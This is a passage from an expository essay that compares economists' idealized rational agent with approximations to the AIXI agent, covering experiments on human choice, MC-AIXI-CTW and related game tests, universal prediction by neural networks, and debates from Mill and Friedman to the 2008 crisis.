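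Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currencies. They reproduced the results for 94 percent of the questions, though the effects were often smaller. This makes it unlikely that the original findings were an accident of one group of students, but it does not show what caused them.

Error is one possible cause of such reversals. Kahneman and Tversky found that 80 percent of people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, while 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. The second question divides both probabilities by four. Suppose that 80 people in a hundred mildly prefer the 3,000 in both questions and 20 strongly prefer the 4,000. In the second question the options differ only a quarter as much, so the 80 might choose almost at random. About 40 of them would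 then join the 20 in picking the 4,000, and the majority would reverse although nobody's underlying preferences had changed.

McGranaghan and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in 2024. They asked 900 people to value gambles, which made it easier to separate preferences from error, and found no systematic inconsistency of this kind. The explanation works less well for Allais's problem, where the two options differ by the same amount in both questions under the theory. If each person's chance of choosing the safer option were the same in both questions, and the two choices were independent, at most 25 percent of people would show Allais's pattern, but 61 percent did in the 1979 study.

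But Allais's pattern is not universal. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments in 2022 and found that the pattern was most likely with large imaginary prizes, and that some experimental designs produced the opposite pattern. Consistent preferences may therefore be a reasonable approximation for some choices between gambles and a poor one for others.

### Refusing free money

The ultimatum game tests the narrow, selfish version of homo economicus. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about her own money should accept any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who knows this should offer almost nothing. Werner Güth and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 1982. In industrial societies, proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and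 responders reject offers below 20 percent about half the time.

These rejections are evidence against selfishness but are compatible with consistent preferences. Suppose a responder gains one point for every dollar she gets and loses half a point for every dollar more that the other player gets. Offered $2 out of $10, she would score 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so she rejects. Offered $3, she would score 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 by accepting, so she accepts. She is maximizing an ordinary utility function that includes the other player's payoff.

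Generous offers are weaker evidence than rejections, because a selfish proposer may offer 40 percent for fear of getting nothing. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), Andreoni and Miller avoided this problem by having people divide money with recipients who could not refuse. They varied the cost of giving, so that giving up a dollar might provide the recipient with 50 cents or three dollars, and checked whether each person's choices fitted a single set of preferences. Many of the 176 participants gave money away, yet only 18 made inconsistent choices, and most of the inconsistencies were minor.

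Most early experiments used university students. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports results from the ultimatum game and related games in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never rejected a low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it.

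People in all fifteen societies deviated from the selfish model, but in different ways. Offers tended to be higher where people cooperated more in their work and traded more in markets. This pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only fifteen societies and many of them had fairly few players. An experimenter who had tested only university students could not have predicted how the Machiguenga or the Au would play.

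### Moving a result outside the laboratory

Traders in Smith's markets could not resell what they bought, as traders in real markets commonly can. In later experiments, people could repeatedly trade an asset that paid dividends over a fixed number of periods. Its value fell as fewer dividends remained, but Ladley says prices often rose above that value and then crashed near the end. Efficiency can also fall when traders take part in several linked markets at once.

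Experimenters can find such limits by changing one condition at a time, which is hard to do in a real economy. But an economist cannot predict how houses or shares will trade from the results of a laboratory market without resale alone. The economist also needs evidence about which conditions hold in the housing or stock market, and whether anything not tested in the laboratory matters there.

The same problem arises with a rolling ball. If μ is 0.2, a ball rolls without slipping on every slope up to about 35 degrees, and careful measurements on gentle slopes would repeatedly confirm the factor of 5/7. On steeper slopes the ball slips and the factor no longer applies. Someone who extended it to a vertical drop would expect a ball to fall 3.5 meters in the first second, but it falls 4.9.

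## Computer experiments with approximations to AIXI

Physicists can smooth a slope, and economists can add traders to an auction, to see whether a model's predictions become more accurate. The comparable experiment for AIXI is to write a program that approximates it, give the program more computing time, and see whether its choices get closer to AIXI's. But nobody can compute AIXI's choices, so researchers have had to rely on scores in games or on simpler ideals that a computer can calculate exactly.

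### MC-AIXI-CTW

Joel Veness and colleagues built the best-known program of this kind, MC-AIXI-CTW, and described it in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). They kept the form of AIXI's equation and replaced the two parts that no computer can carry out.

Context-tree weighting (CTW) replaces AIXI's sum over all programs. Its hypotheses are trees that use the most recent bits of the agent's history to assign a probability to the next bit. A tree's weight halves with every bit needed to describe it, as a program's does in AIXI. There are 458,330 trees that use at most the last five bits, and vastly more that use longer histories. CTW averages over all of them, but its computation per bit grows only in proportion to how far back the trees go.

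Monte Carlo tree search (the "MC") replaces exhaustive planning. The program uses its context trees to simulate hundreds or thousands of possible futures and runs more simulations of moves that have gone well so far. With enough simulations, it finds the best plan according to the context trees' predictions, up to a fixed number of moves ahead.

The short horizon also changes how the agent explores. AIXI counts the value of information over its whole life, but MC-AIXI-CTW looked no more than 12 moves ahead in these tests, which is often too few for new information to increase its reward. The researchers therefore made it choose some moves at random, less and less often as it learned.

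The researchers tested the program on eight small games. One was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with rock and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper for one round. Scissors breaks even on average against random play, and one time in three it sets up a certain win. These certain wins make up a quarter of all rounds on average, so the best possible average score is 0.25 per round. The program achieved this score.

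| Game | Average reward per move | With a simpler planner | Moves of experience | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5,000 | 250 |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Extended tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 0.24 | 25,000 | 500 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 0.59 | 500,000 | 2,500 |
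| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 250 |

The simpler planner tries each possible next move and assumes that every later move will be random. Using it made a large difference only in extended tiger, where the agent has to listen for a tiger while sitting, then stand up, then open the door that hides gold. Because the planner assumes random later moves, it predicts that it will open the wrong door. Its score of −0.97 is close to the −1 per move that an agent would get by listening forever. In the other games, learning how the game worked mattered much more than planning.

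The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. On each move, the program received 16 bits about nearby walls, visible ghosts and food it could see or smell, rather than a view of the whole maze. Each move added 26 bits to the history, and the trees used only the last 96 bits, which is fewer than four moves. The program still learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, though it never learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score rose with experience and with the number of simulations.

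More computing power improves the program but does not make it converge to AIXI. More simulations bring it closer to the best plan its trees allow, and deeper trees help only if the next bit depends on recent ones. AIXI would soon predict the binary digits of pi, because a short program can print them. As far as anyone knows, the last thousand digits don't help a tree predict the next one.

### An agent that does not plan

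In 2026 researchers were still using some of the same games. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduced an agent called AIQI that neither models its environment nor simulates the future. After each move it waits for the next few rewards, adds them up with more weight on the earlier ones, and stores the total with the move. To choose a move, it predicts this total for every available move and picks the one with the highest prediction, except for a small share of moves that it picks at random.

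Kim and Lee built a version with context trees and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW in rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Their agent did better for the same computing time. But to keep the running time manageable, they stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 moves, and in the original tests it had needed five million to master Kuhn poker. They accept that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. Their experiment doesn't show which agent would come closer to AIXI if both had much more computing time.

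Kim and Lee's theorem makes high scores harder to interpret as evidence that an agent is close to AIXI. With suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best reward still available to it. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that never acts at random, such as AIXI, cannot guarantee this for margins below a quarter. By this standard, an agent can therefore improve by becoming less like AIXI. But the theorem requires AIQI's hypotheses to include a correct account of the rewards that follow from its own behavior. Kim and Lee can meet that condition with a reflective oracle, but nothing guarantees it for context trees.

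### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to approximate Solomonoff prediction without writing down any hypotheses. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained neural networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. Apart from the limits on time and length, random programs produce outputs with the probabilities of the Solomonoff prior. A network that predicted these outputs as well as possible would therefore nearly match Solomonoff induction within those limits.

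Most random programs print dull output, but the researchers got 137 times as many interesting ones by favoring certain sequences of instructions. They proved that sampling programs this way still gives a Solomonoff prior, but for a different universal machine. The choice of machine is therefore a practical decision about training data here, though it had looked like a philosophical difficulty.

The experiments covered five kinds of network in three sizes, each trained on up to 64 million sequences, and larger networks generally predicted better. Only one test, which used data from random context trees, shows clearly how close the networks came to the ideal. Context-tree weighting is the exact ideal for such data, and the largest transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) matched it. So did the largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a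 running memory.

Nobody can calculate Solomonoff induction's loss on the output of random programs, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper limit on that loss. If a 60-bit program printed a sequence, Solomonoff induction loses at most 60 bits on it. All the networks lost less than this limit. But other programs may print the same sequence, so Solomonoff induction might lose only 20 bits. A network that lost 50 bits would then be under the limit but still lose 30 bits more than Solomonoff induction.

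The networks trained on random programs also did somewhat better on new tasks, such as reversing a string, though the transformers' gain in accuracy was small. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) likewise reports that training a network on random computations, before anyone has chosen a task, helps it learn later.

The researchers also tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, after training them on sequences of 256. Context-tree weighting works equally well at any length, but the LSTMs got somewhat worse on the longer sequences and the transformers failed badly. The largest transformer had made almost the same predictions as the ideal on the shorter sequences, but it must have used a different procedure.

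### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026) extends this reasoning to language models. Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time and half from one that lands heads 30 percent of the time. The best prediction for the first flip is a 50 percent chance of heads. It rises to 58 percent after one head and 64 percent after two, because each head makes it more likely that the sequence came from the first coin. A network that minimizes its average loss has to learn to make these adjustments, even though its internal settings stay fixed once training ends.

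If the sources were all possible programs, with shorter programs given more weight, the best predictor would be Solomonoff's. Internet text comes from many processes, including people who write code and prove theorems. Genewein and colleagues therefore regard large-scale pretraining as an approximation to universal prediction, limited by the size of the network and heavily biased toward what people write.

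Their evidence includes a result on compression, which is mathematically equivalent to prediction. Chinchilla, a language model trained only on text, compressed image data to 48 percent of its original size, compared with 61.7 percent for the image format PNG. It compressed audio to 21 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the audio format FLAC. A model that had learned only the statistics of English should not have been able to do this.

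These figures ignore the size of the model. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the researchers used it to compress one gigabyte of data. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, point out that large pretrained models do worse than standard compression programs once the models' own size is counted. Much smaller networks can beat the standard programs even with their size counted, but only on kinds of data they were trained on. Whether the size should count depends on the reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues favor a machine that already holds everything the learner knows, so the model's size adds nothing to the total.

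*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a compressor can exploit statistical regularities without weighting programs by their length. Suppose one forecaster uses Laplace's rule on a biased coin and another uses the share of heads in the last 10,000 flips. After enough flips they will make nearly the same predictions, but neither has considered any programs. Agreement in the limit is therefore weak evidence that two predictors work in the same way, or that they will agree on unfamiliar data. The transformers that failed on longer sequences are a direct example.

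The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that pretraining yields predictions close to the ideal's on data like the training data. How the network makes those predictions doesn't matter to someone who needs only the predictions, but it does matter to someone who wants to infer from AIXI what a language model would do in a new situation.

### What a small average error can hide

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, October 2026) proves a bound on the error of an approximate predictor. If the predictor's average total loss exceeds the ideal's by at most η bits, its extra squared error, summed over all predictions, is at most 0.69η on average. This average is taken over environments, with the same weights that define the ideal.

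For a single environment with weight w, the extra error can be of order η/w. Li and Teng show how this happens. Suppose a predictor copies the ideal except after one opening sequence, which has a probability of one in a million under the ideal. After that opening, the predictor guesses at random for 10,000 bits. Its average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits, but in an environment that always begins this way, the random guesses add up to a squared error of 5,000. If that environment has a weight of about one in a million, the ideal's total error there is at most 14.

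Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight and doubles the possible error. A network can therefore have an excellent average score and still do terribly in a rare environment. Changing the universal machine changes which environments are rare. If programs for two machines differ in length by at most 10 bits, the bound on the average error can grow by a factor of about a million. Li and Teng also suggest giving important kinds of task a larger share of the training data. If one kind makes up 5 percent of the data, the extra error on it is of order 20η, however rare it was before.

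Genewein and colleagues split a network's loss into three parts: the randomness of the source, the ideal's error and the network's distance from the ideal. These parts add up to the loss on average over sources, but Li and Teng's result implies that for a particular source, the network's distance from the ideal can be far larger than its average.

An agent makes the problem worse because it chooses which situations it will face. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) notes that a planner tends to choose moves whose results its model overestimates. Suppose the training data come from an agent that opened a certain door in one episode out of a thousand, and the new agent always opens it. The bound on the average prediction loss then grows a thousandfold. If total reward runs from 0 to 1 and η is 0.0001 bits, the agent's estimate of its own reward could be off by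 as much as 0.19. Reducing η by a factor of 100 reduces this error bound only by a factor of 10.

If nobody opened the door in training, a model can predict the training data perfectly and still be wrong about what is behind the door. The agent with a dogmatic prior failed in the same way, because it could not learn about button B by pressing button A.

### Whether language models choose consistently

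AIXI's preferences are consistent because it maximizes a single quantity, its expected total reward. Economists and computer scientists have tested whether language models' preferences are also consistent, using methods much like those used on people.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023) gave an early ChatGPT model a series of budgets to divide between two options, in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with another person. In all four areas, the model's choices fitted a single set of preferences better than human participants' choices did. The model became less consistent when the researchers worded the choices differently, although wording should not affect an agent with fixed preferences.

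In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models of different ability which of two outcomes they preferred. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, and their choices between gambles came closer to maximizing expected utility. This is the best evidence that language models approach the broad homo economicus as they improve.

The absence of circular preferences is weak evidence that the models approach AIXI, because a program that always prefers whichever outcome comes first in the alphabet also has no circular preferences, and it neither learns nor plans. The models also only answered questions about outcomes and did not have to bring them about, so the results do not show whether the models would pursue the same preferences through a long task.

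A forecaster's beliefs must also be consistent, meaning that its current probability should equal the average of its possible next probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. For example, a forecaster that uses Laplace's rule and has seen two heads in three coin flips gives heads a probability of 60 percent. This will rise to 67 percent after a head or fall to 50 percent after a tail, and the weighted average is 60 percent. A forecaster that violates this requirement can predict which way its probability will move on average. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues found systematic violations in state-of-the-art language models.

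Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts consistent beliefs only for a perfectly trained network, and that the violations occur because real models fall short of that ideal. This reply is fair if someone can independently measure how far they fall short. Otherwise it is open to Sterkenburg's objection that anything can count as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor.

### Computing power as a control parameter

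The number of simulations is a control parameter for planning with a given set of hypotheses. For prediction, Li and Teng's η is a control parameter with a known rate, which AIXI had lacked. But measuring η requires the ideal predictor's loss, which researchers can calculate for coins and context trees but not for all computable environments. Model size and computing time are easy to measure, and larger networks tend to have lower losses, but nobody has shown how fast η falls as either one grows. An engineer can calculate the error of the ideal gas law from a gas's measured density, but nobody can yet calculate from similar measurements how far a language model falls short of Solomonoff's predictor.

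None of the game experiments tests AIXI's separation from its environment. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game restarts and the agent keeps everything it has learned. The opponents in rock-paper-scissors, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker follow fixed rules, so the agent never plays against another learner. Kim and Lee prove that several AIQI agents playing together would settle near an equilibrium, in which none could gain much by changing its strategy alone, but the proof needs the same condition on the agents' hypotheses, and they did not run the experiment. AIQI also predicts the results of its own future behavior, which is a small step toward an agent that is part of its environment, but the game still cannot affect its memory or processor.

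Even with a million times as many simulations, the Pac-Man program might play perfectly, but the maze would still have no square where the program could rewrite its score or shut down its own search. To test what AIXI leaves out, someone would have to build a maze with such a square.

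## The dispute over rational choice and what it showed

Researchers have been testing approximations to AIXI for less than twenty years, while economists have argued about homo economicus for almost two centuries, and governments have acted on models that include it. The history of the economic dispute shows how people respond when the evidence goes against an idealized agent, and which of their defenses hold up.

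### Mill's deliberate abstraction

Mill denied that any economist was ever so absurd as to think people want only wealth. He compared assuming this in economics to Euclid's definition of a line as having length but no breadth. Astronomers could explain the planets' orbits only after studying the pull toward the sun separately from a planet's forward motion. Economists, he argued, should likewise work out what people would do if they wanted only wealth, and then allow for other motives. He included two other motives from the start, dislike of work and the desire to enjoy things now, because they accompany the pursuit of wealth everywhere.

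Mill thought economists had to begin this way because they could rarely run experiments. To learn from observation alone whether trade barriers make a country richer, they would need two countries alike in everything except trade policy.

John Stuart Mill called the omitted influences disturbing causes and compared them to friction, whose effect people had first guessed at and later learned to calculate. He worried that nobody can be sure of having found them all. Careful reasoning can make this worse, because a tidy argument makes people less likely to suspect that something is missing. He therefore wanted economists to compare their conclusions with events, since a mismatch is often the only sign of an overlooked cause.

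Adding the disturbing causes back is simple only if motives combine as forces do. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten day-care centers in Haifa, where some parents picked up their children late. Six of the centers introduced a small fine. The number of late parents at those centers roughly doubled, even though the fine gave parents another reason to be on time. One explanation is that parents who had felt guilty about being late now saw the extra time as something they could buy. If so, the fine weakened an old motive while adding a new one, and no one could have predicted the result by studying each motive separately.

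### Friedman's leaves and billiard player

Mill treated a false assumption as a reason for caution, but Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that it was no objection to a theory that predicted well. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later book with the same title as Friedman's essay, describes the essay as the most cited and most controversial writing on method in twentieth-century economics.

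Friedman asked readers to suppose that each leaf on a tree tries to get as much sunlight as it can, knows the relevant physics and can move instantly to any free position. The assumption is absurd, but it correctly predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side of a tree, and that they won't be if something shades that side. Similarly, one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he solves the equations of motion before each one. He doesn't, but he would not be an expert if his shots differed much from those the equations give.

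Friedman said the same of firms. Managers may set prices by habit or guesswork, but firms whose choices happen to be profitable grow, and the others shrink. He thought asking managers how they set prices was about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

Friedman did not think a theory that works for one purpose will work for every other. He predicted that economists could treat cigarette makers as perfect competitors when estimating how a tax would affect prices. The same assumption would have misled them about price controls during the Second World War. Costs were rising, so competitive firms would have produced less at the fixed price, but cigarette makers produced much more. He thought they were protecting their brands and market shares.

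He added that economists would doubtless have foreseen this, and that such judgment comes from experience and cannot be reduced to rules. But the only things an experienced economist seems likely to have looked at before the war are the small number of firms and the importance of brands. Looking at those means checking whether the assumptions of perfect competition are true.

### Whether good predictions carry over

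The economist Paul Samuelson called Friedman's view the "F-Twist". He complained that Friedman was wrong to think factual inaccuracy "anything but a demerit" in a theory (quoted in Ben-Haim, 2012, *Positivism, Axioms, and Responsible Decision Making*). His argument was partly logical, as bcmullins (2020) explains in *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*. A theory has many consequences, and economists usually test only a few. If those turn out to be true, they support the part of the theory that implies them and leave the rest untested.

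A tax shows how small that part can be. Suppose, as in the earlier pollution example, that buyers will pay 100 − Q for the last of Q units and each unit costs 20 to make. The government then imposes a tax of 10 per unit.

| How firms set the price | Price before the tax | Price after the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 20 | 30 |
| Monopoly | 60 | 65 |
| Habit: add a quarter to the cost | 25 | 37.50 |

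The price rises under all three theories, so an economist who predicts a rise and observes one learns almost nothing about whether firms compete or maximize anything. Only the size of the rise could distinguish the theories, but economic theories often predict only the direction of a change.

Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organizations, objected in 1963 that economists had not tested even the prediction Friedman relied on. The theory assumes that managers want the highest possible profit and can calculate how to get it, and it concludes that prices and quantities are the ones that maximize profits. Friedman's defense allows the assumptions to be false if the conclusion is true. But nobody had observed whether firms' prices and quantities were the most profitable ones, and Simon could not imagine how anyone would, since an economist is no better than the firm at finding the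 best price. The argument that only profit-maximizers survive has the same problem, because nobody can identify the profit-maximizers.

Simon proposed a different justification for false assumptions, which he called continuity of approximation. If real conditions are close enough to the ideal ones, conclusions drawn from the ideal will be approximately right. This explains why Galileo could reason about a vacuum. But nearly ideal conditions can produce results far from the ideal, as with the drag on a ball in a fluid of very low viscosity, so the principle has to be checked for each conclusion.

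The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's rule to buying a used car after a test drive without looking under the hood. The test drive would be enough if it covered everything the buyer will do with the car. bcmullins applies the comparison to machine learning. Two statistical models may fit the same data equally well, but one may produce wild outputs for unusual inputs, and a programmer can sometimes see this from the model's form.

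Suppose someone replaces the cloth on the billiard player's table with a much slower one. If he really solved the equations, he would put in the new friction and make the next shot, but if he had learned by practice, he would leave the ball short until he adjusted. The equations predict his shots well on the old cloth because practice has corrected his mistakes there, which gives no reason to expect them to predict his shots well on the new one.

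Economic relationships can change in this way when people learn. Ben-Haim gives the example of American inflation, which stayed between about 1 and 1.6 percent from 1961 to 1965. Extending a straight line through those years gives less than 2 percent for 1966, but actual inflation was about 3 percent. In the 1960s many economists believed that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting somewhat higher inflation. Friedman himself predicted in 1967 that this would stop working once workers expected the inflation and asked for higher wages. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. Friedman had based his prediction on how workers form expectations, which is the kind of evidence that critics wanted economists to use.

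### Satisficing

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) had already proposed replacing homo economicus with an agent that needs only the information and computing ability that real organisms have. This agent sets an aspiration level, a result that is good enough, and takes the first option that reaches it. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon later called this satisficing.

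One of his examples was a person selling a house. Suppose offers arrive one at a time, each is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and waiting for each one costs the seller $200. The best policy is to accept the first offer of at least $18,000. On average, this takes five offers and brings in $18,000 after costs. A seller who is satisfied with $15,000 needs two offers and ends up with $17,100 on average, about 5 percent less.

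Calculating the $18,000 threshold requires knowing the range of offers. If offers actually run from $8,000 to $16,000, a seller who sticks to $18,000 never sells. A seller who holds out for $15,000 averages $13,900 after costs, close to the best possible $14,200. A seller who lowers their aspirations after each disappointment will sell in either market. An ideally rational seller would also learn from the offers, but would have to start with a probability for every possible pattern of offers.

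Economists have often replied that satisficing is just maximizing with the cost of searching included. In simple cases like this one, they can do the calculation. But a person who has to work out how much more thinking is worthwhile has a second problem to solve, which may be harder than the first. That is why Simon's agent replaces homo economicus instead of correcting him. Van der Waals added terms to the ideal gas law, and setting them to zero recovers it, but Simon changed how the agent chooses, so there may be no similar way to recover homo economicus from his model.

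The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Simon describes firms in his theory as groups of cooperating people who look for acceptable solutions. Yet in his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Friedman and other distinguished economists had placed such research outside economics. In their view, he said, psychologists could study how people decide as long as they did not claim to be doing economics. This restriction protected the ideal of rational choice by reducing what it had to explain.

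### Sen's rational fools

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen criticized what economists infer from consistent choices. If a person chooses x when y was available, economists say that she prefers x, and they often assume that x makes her better off. On that reasoning, anyone who chooses consistently counts as pursuing her own interest, even if she gives everything away.

Sen distinguished two reasons for helping others, sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes someone feel ill and she gives money to stop it, she acts from sympathy, and she is better off when the torture stops. If hearing about it doesn't make her feel worse, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act, she acts from commitment. Commitment can lead her to choose an option that she knows will leave her worse off than another would.

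A utility function can describe both people's choices, but it cannot also measure their welfare, because the committed person chooses against her own welfare. An economist who wants to predict donations may not care about the difference, but one who uses the donations to estimate how much the donors benefit will get the wrong answer. Sen thought that a person who used a single ranking for her interests, welfare, moral views and choices would be a fool. Such a person could be perfectly consistent, so experiments designed to find inconsistent choices, such as Allais's, do not test Sen's objection.

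### When simple rules do better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further than Simon. In his view, simple rules can give better results than optimization, besides taking less effort.

One such rule, called take-the-best, can guess which of two cities is larger. It checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first clue that distinguishes the cities. If the first clue is whether a city has a top soccer team, and only one of the two does, the rule picks that city without checking the other clues. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best on twenty problems against multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together. On the data used to set up the methods, regression was right 77 percent of the time and take-the-best 75 percent. On new data, regression fell to 68 percent and take-the-best to 71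 percent.

Regression has more numbers to estimate, so it can fit accidents in the data instead of real patterns. The same problem arises with investments. Suppose one fund truly earns 1 percentage point a year more than another, and each fund's returns typically vary by 20 points from year to year, independently of the other's. Assuming the two are equal gives an error of 1 point, while estimating the difference from ten years of returns typically gives an error of about 9 points. Reducing that typical error to 1 point would take about 800 years of data.

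Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested this in 2009 by comparing fourteen methods of optimizing a portfolio with dividing the money equally. None consistently beat equal division across seven datasets. They estimated that standard optimization would need about 250 years of monthly returns to do better than equal division among 25 assets.

These results are evidence against a limited investor putting rough estimates into a formula designed for someone who knows the true values. They do not show that an agent with correct probabilities should ignore those probabilities. An investor who knew the true average returns would do at least as well by optimizing as by dividing the money equally. Simple rules also have limits. Equal division would be a poor choice if one of the assets were plainly a fraud, and take-the-best can fail when many weak clues together outweigh the strongest.

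### Why anyone votes

Political scientists have applied homo economicus to elections since the 1950s, with an awkward result. Let p be the chance that one vote decides the election, B the benefit to the voter if her candidate wins, and C the cost of voting. Voting then has a net value of

$$pB-C$$

Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If her preferred candidate's victory is worth $10,000 to her, the expected benefit of voting is about a sixtieth of a cent. If voting takes half an hour that she values at $5, the cost is 30,000 times the expected benefit. Voting would be worthwhile only if the victory were worth at least $300 million to her. Yet about six in ten eligible Americans voted in that election.

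In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term D for the satisfaction of doing one's duty:

$$pB-C+D$$

A person with D above $5 now votes. This may well be true, since many people do say they vote out of duty. But if the only evidence of D is that people vote, the model is compatible with any turnout. If nobody had voted, economists could have concluded that everyone's D was below $5. In *Beyond Homo Economicus*, Alexiou (2025) reports a similar complaint that economists treat apparently irrational behavior as a matter of taste and so never count it against the model.

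The remedy is to say in advance what D depends on. Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent letters to households before a 2006 primary election in Michigan. Turnout was 29.7 percent among households that received no letter and 31.5 percent among those reminded of their civic duty. It was 37.8 percent among those who received a list of who in the neighborhood had voted before, with a promise to send an updated list after the election. The letters barely changed the chance of deciding the election or the cost of voting, so the differences in turnout are evidence of D that doesn't depend on assuming the model is right. Much of D seems to be concern about what the neighbors think.

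Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan changed B instead. Suppose a voter believes that the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans. A 1 in 60 million chance of providing that benefit is worth $500 in total. If she values a dollar for a stranger at ten cents, her vote is worth $50 to her, ten times its cost. In larger electorates the chance of deciding the election falls, but the number of people affected grows, so this version explains why turnout does not vanish in large countries. It could also turn out to be false, because it implies, for instance, that people who expect an election to affect only themselves will rarely vote.

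### Green and Shapiro's charges

In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), Donald Green and Ian Shapiro argued that the trouble over voting was typical of rational choice research in political science. In their view, researchers often started with a known fact and adjusted the model until it fitted. They left terms such as D so vague that no observation could count against them, looked mainly for cases that agreed with the theory, and stopped applying it to a subject when it failed there. Green and Shapiro traced these habits to a desire to show that one theory explains everything. They thought researchers should begin with a problem and use whatever explains it.

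Dennis Chong replied that the critics had no comparable theory to offer in its place. Friedman had made the same demand in 1953, when he wrote that complaints about unrealistic assumptions were irrelevant unless a different theory predicted better. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to abandon the model before there is an alternative, but it does not make the model's predictions true. Before Prandtl, for example, nobody had a good theory of drag at low viscosity, but people were still right to disbelieve the theory that predicted zero drag.

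Other defenders stopped claiming to explain why people vote and tried to predict when turnout would change. If C rises, for example, fewer people should vote. Brad Gomez, Thomas Hansford and George Krause studied fourteen presidential elections and found that an extra inch of rain reduced turnout by nearly one percentage point. A model can be right about such changes and wrong about the overall level. But many theories predict that people will go out less in the rain, so this finding is weak evidence for the model, much like a correct prediction that a tax will raise prices.

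### The crisis of 2008

Before 2008, many central banks studied the economy with models in which one representative household plans its spending far into the future. A well-known model by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters had no banks, and nobody in it could default on a debt.

This omission matters little in ordinary times but a great deal when banks are short of capital. Suppose a bank owns $100 of assets, bought with $96 of borrowed money and $4 of its own. If the assets lose 1 percent, they are worth $99 and the bank's own stake falls to $3. To get back to $25 of assets for every dollar of its own, it has to sell $24 of them. A 4 percent loss would have wiped out its stake. If many banks sell at once, prices fall further and the banks have to sell again. Something similar happened when American house prices fell and mortgage investments lost value. Unemployment rose from 5 percent at the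 end of 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009.

Robert Solow told a congressional hearing in 2010 that the standard models treated the economy as a single person carrying out a rational plan, and so left out the conflicts and coordination failures of a real economy. V. V. Chari replied at the hearing that critics were describing old models and that newer ones included unemployment, trouble in credit markets and differences between households.

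Robert Lucas defended the forecasts themselves. In 2007 the Federal Reserve had used its model to predict that a large fall in house prices would do only modest damage. According to Lucas, this was a forecast of what would happen if there were no financial crisis, not an assurance that there would be none. In Musgrave's terms, Lucas read the absence of a crisis as a domain assumption. That may be what the forecasters meant, but such a forecast is of little use to someone who needs to know whether falling house prices will cause a crisis. Lucas also argued that nobody can reliably predict sudden falls in asset prices, because investors who saw one coming would sell at once and make it happen sooner. This explains why economists could not predict the date of the crisis, but they should still have noticed how much banks had borrowed, just as engineers can find a weak bridge without knowing when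 it will collapse.

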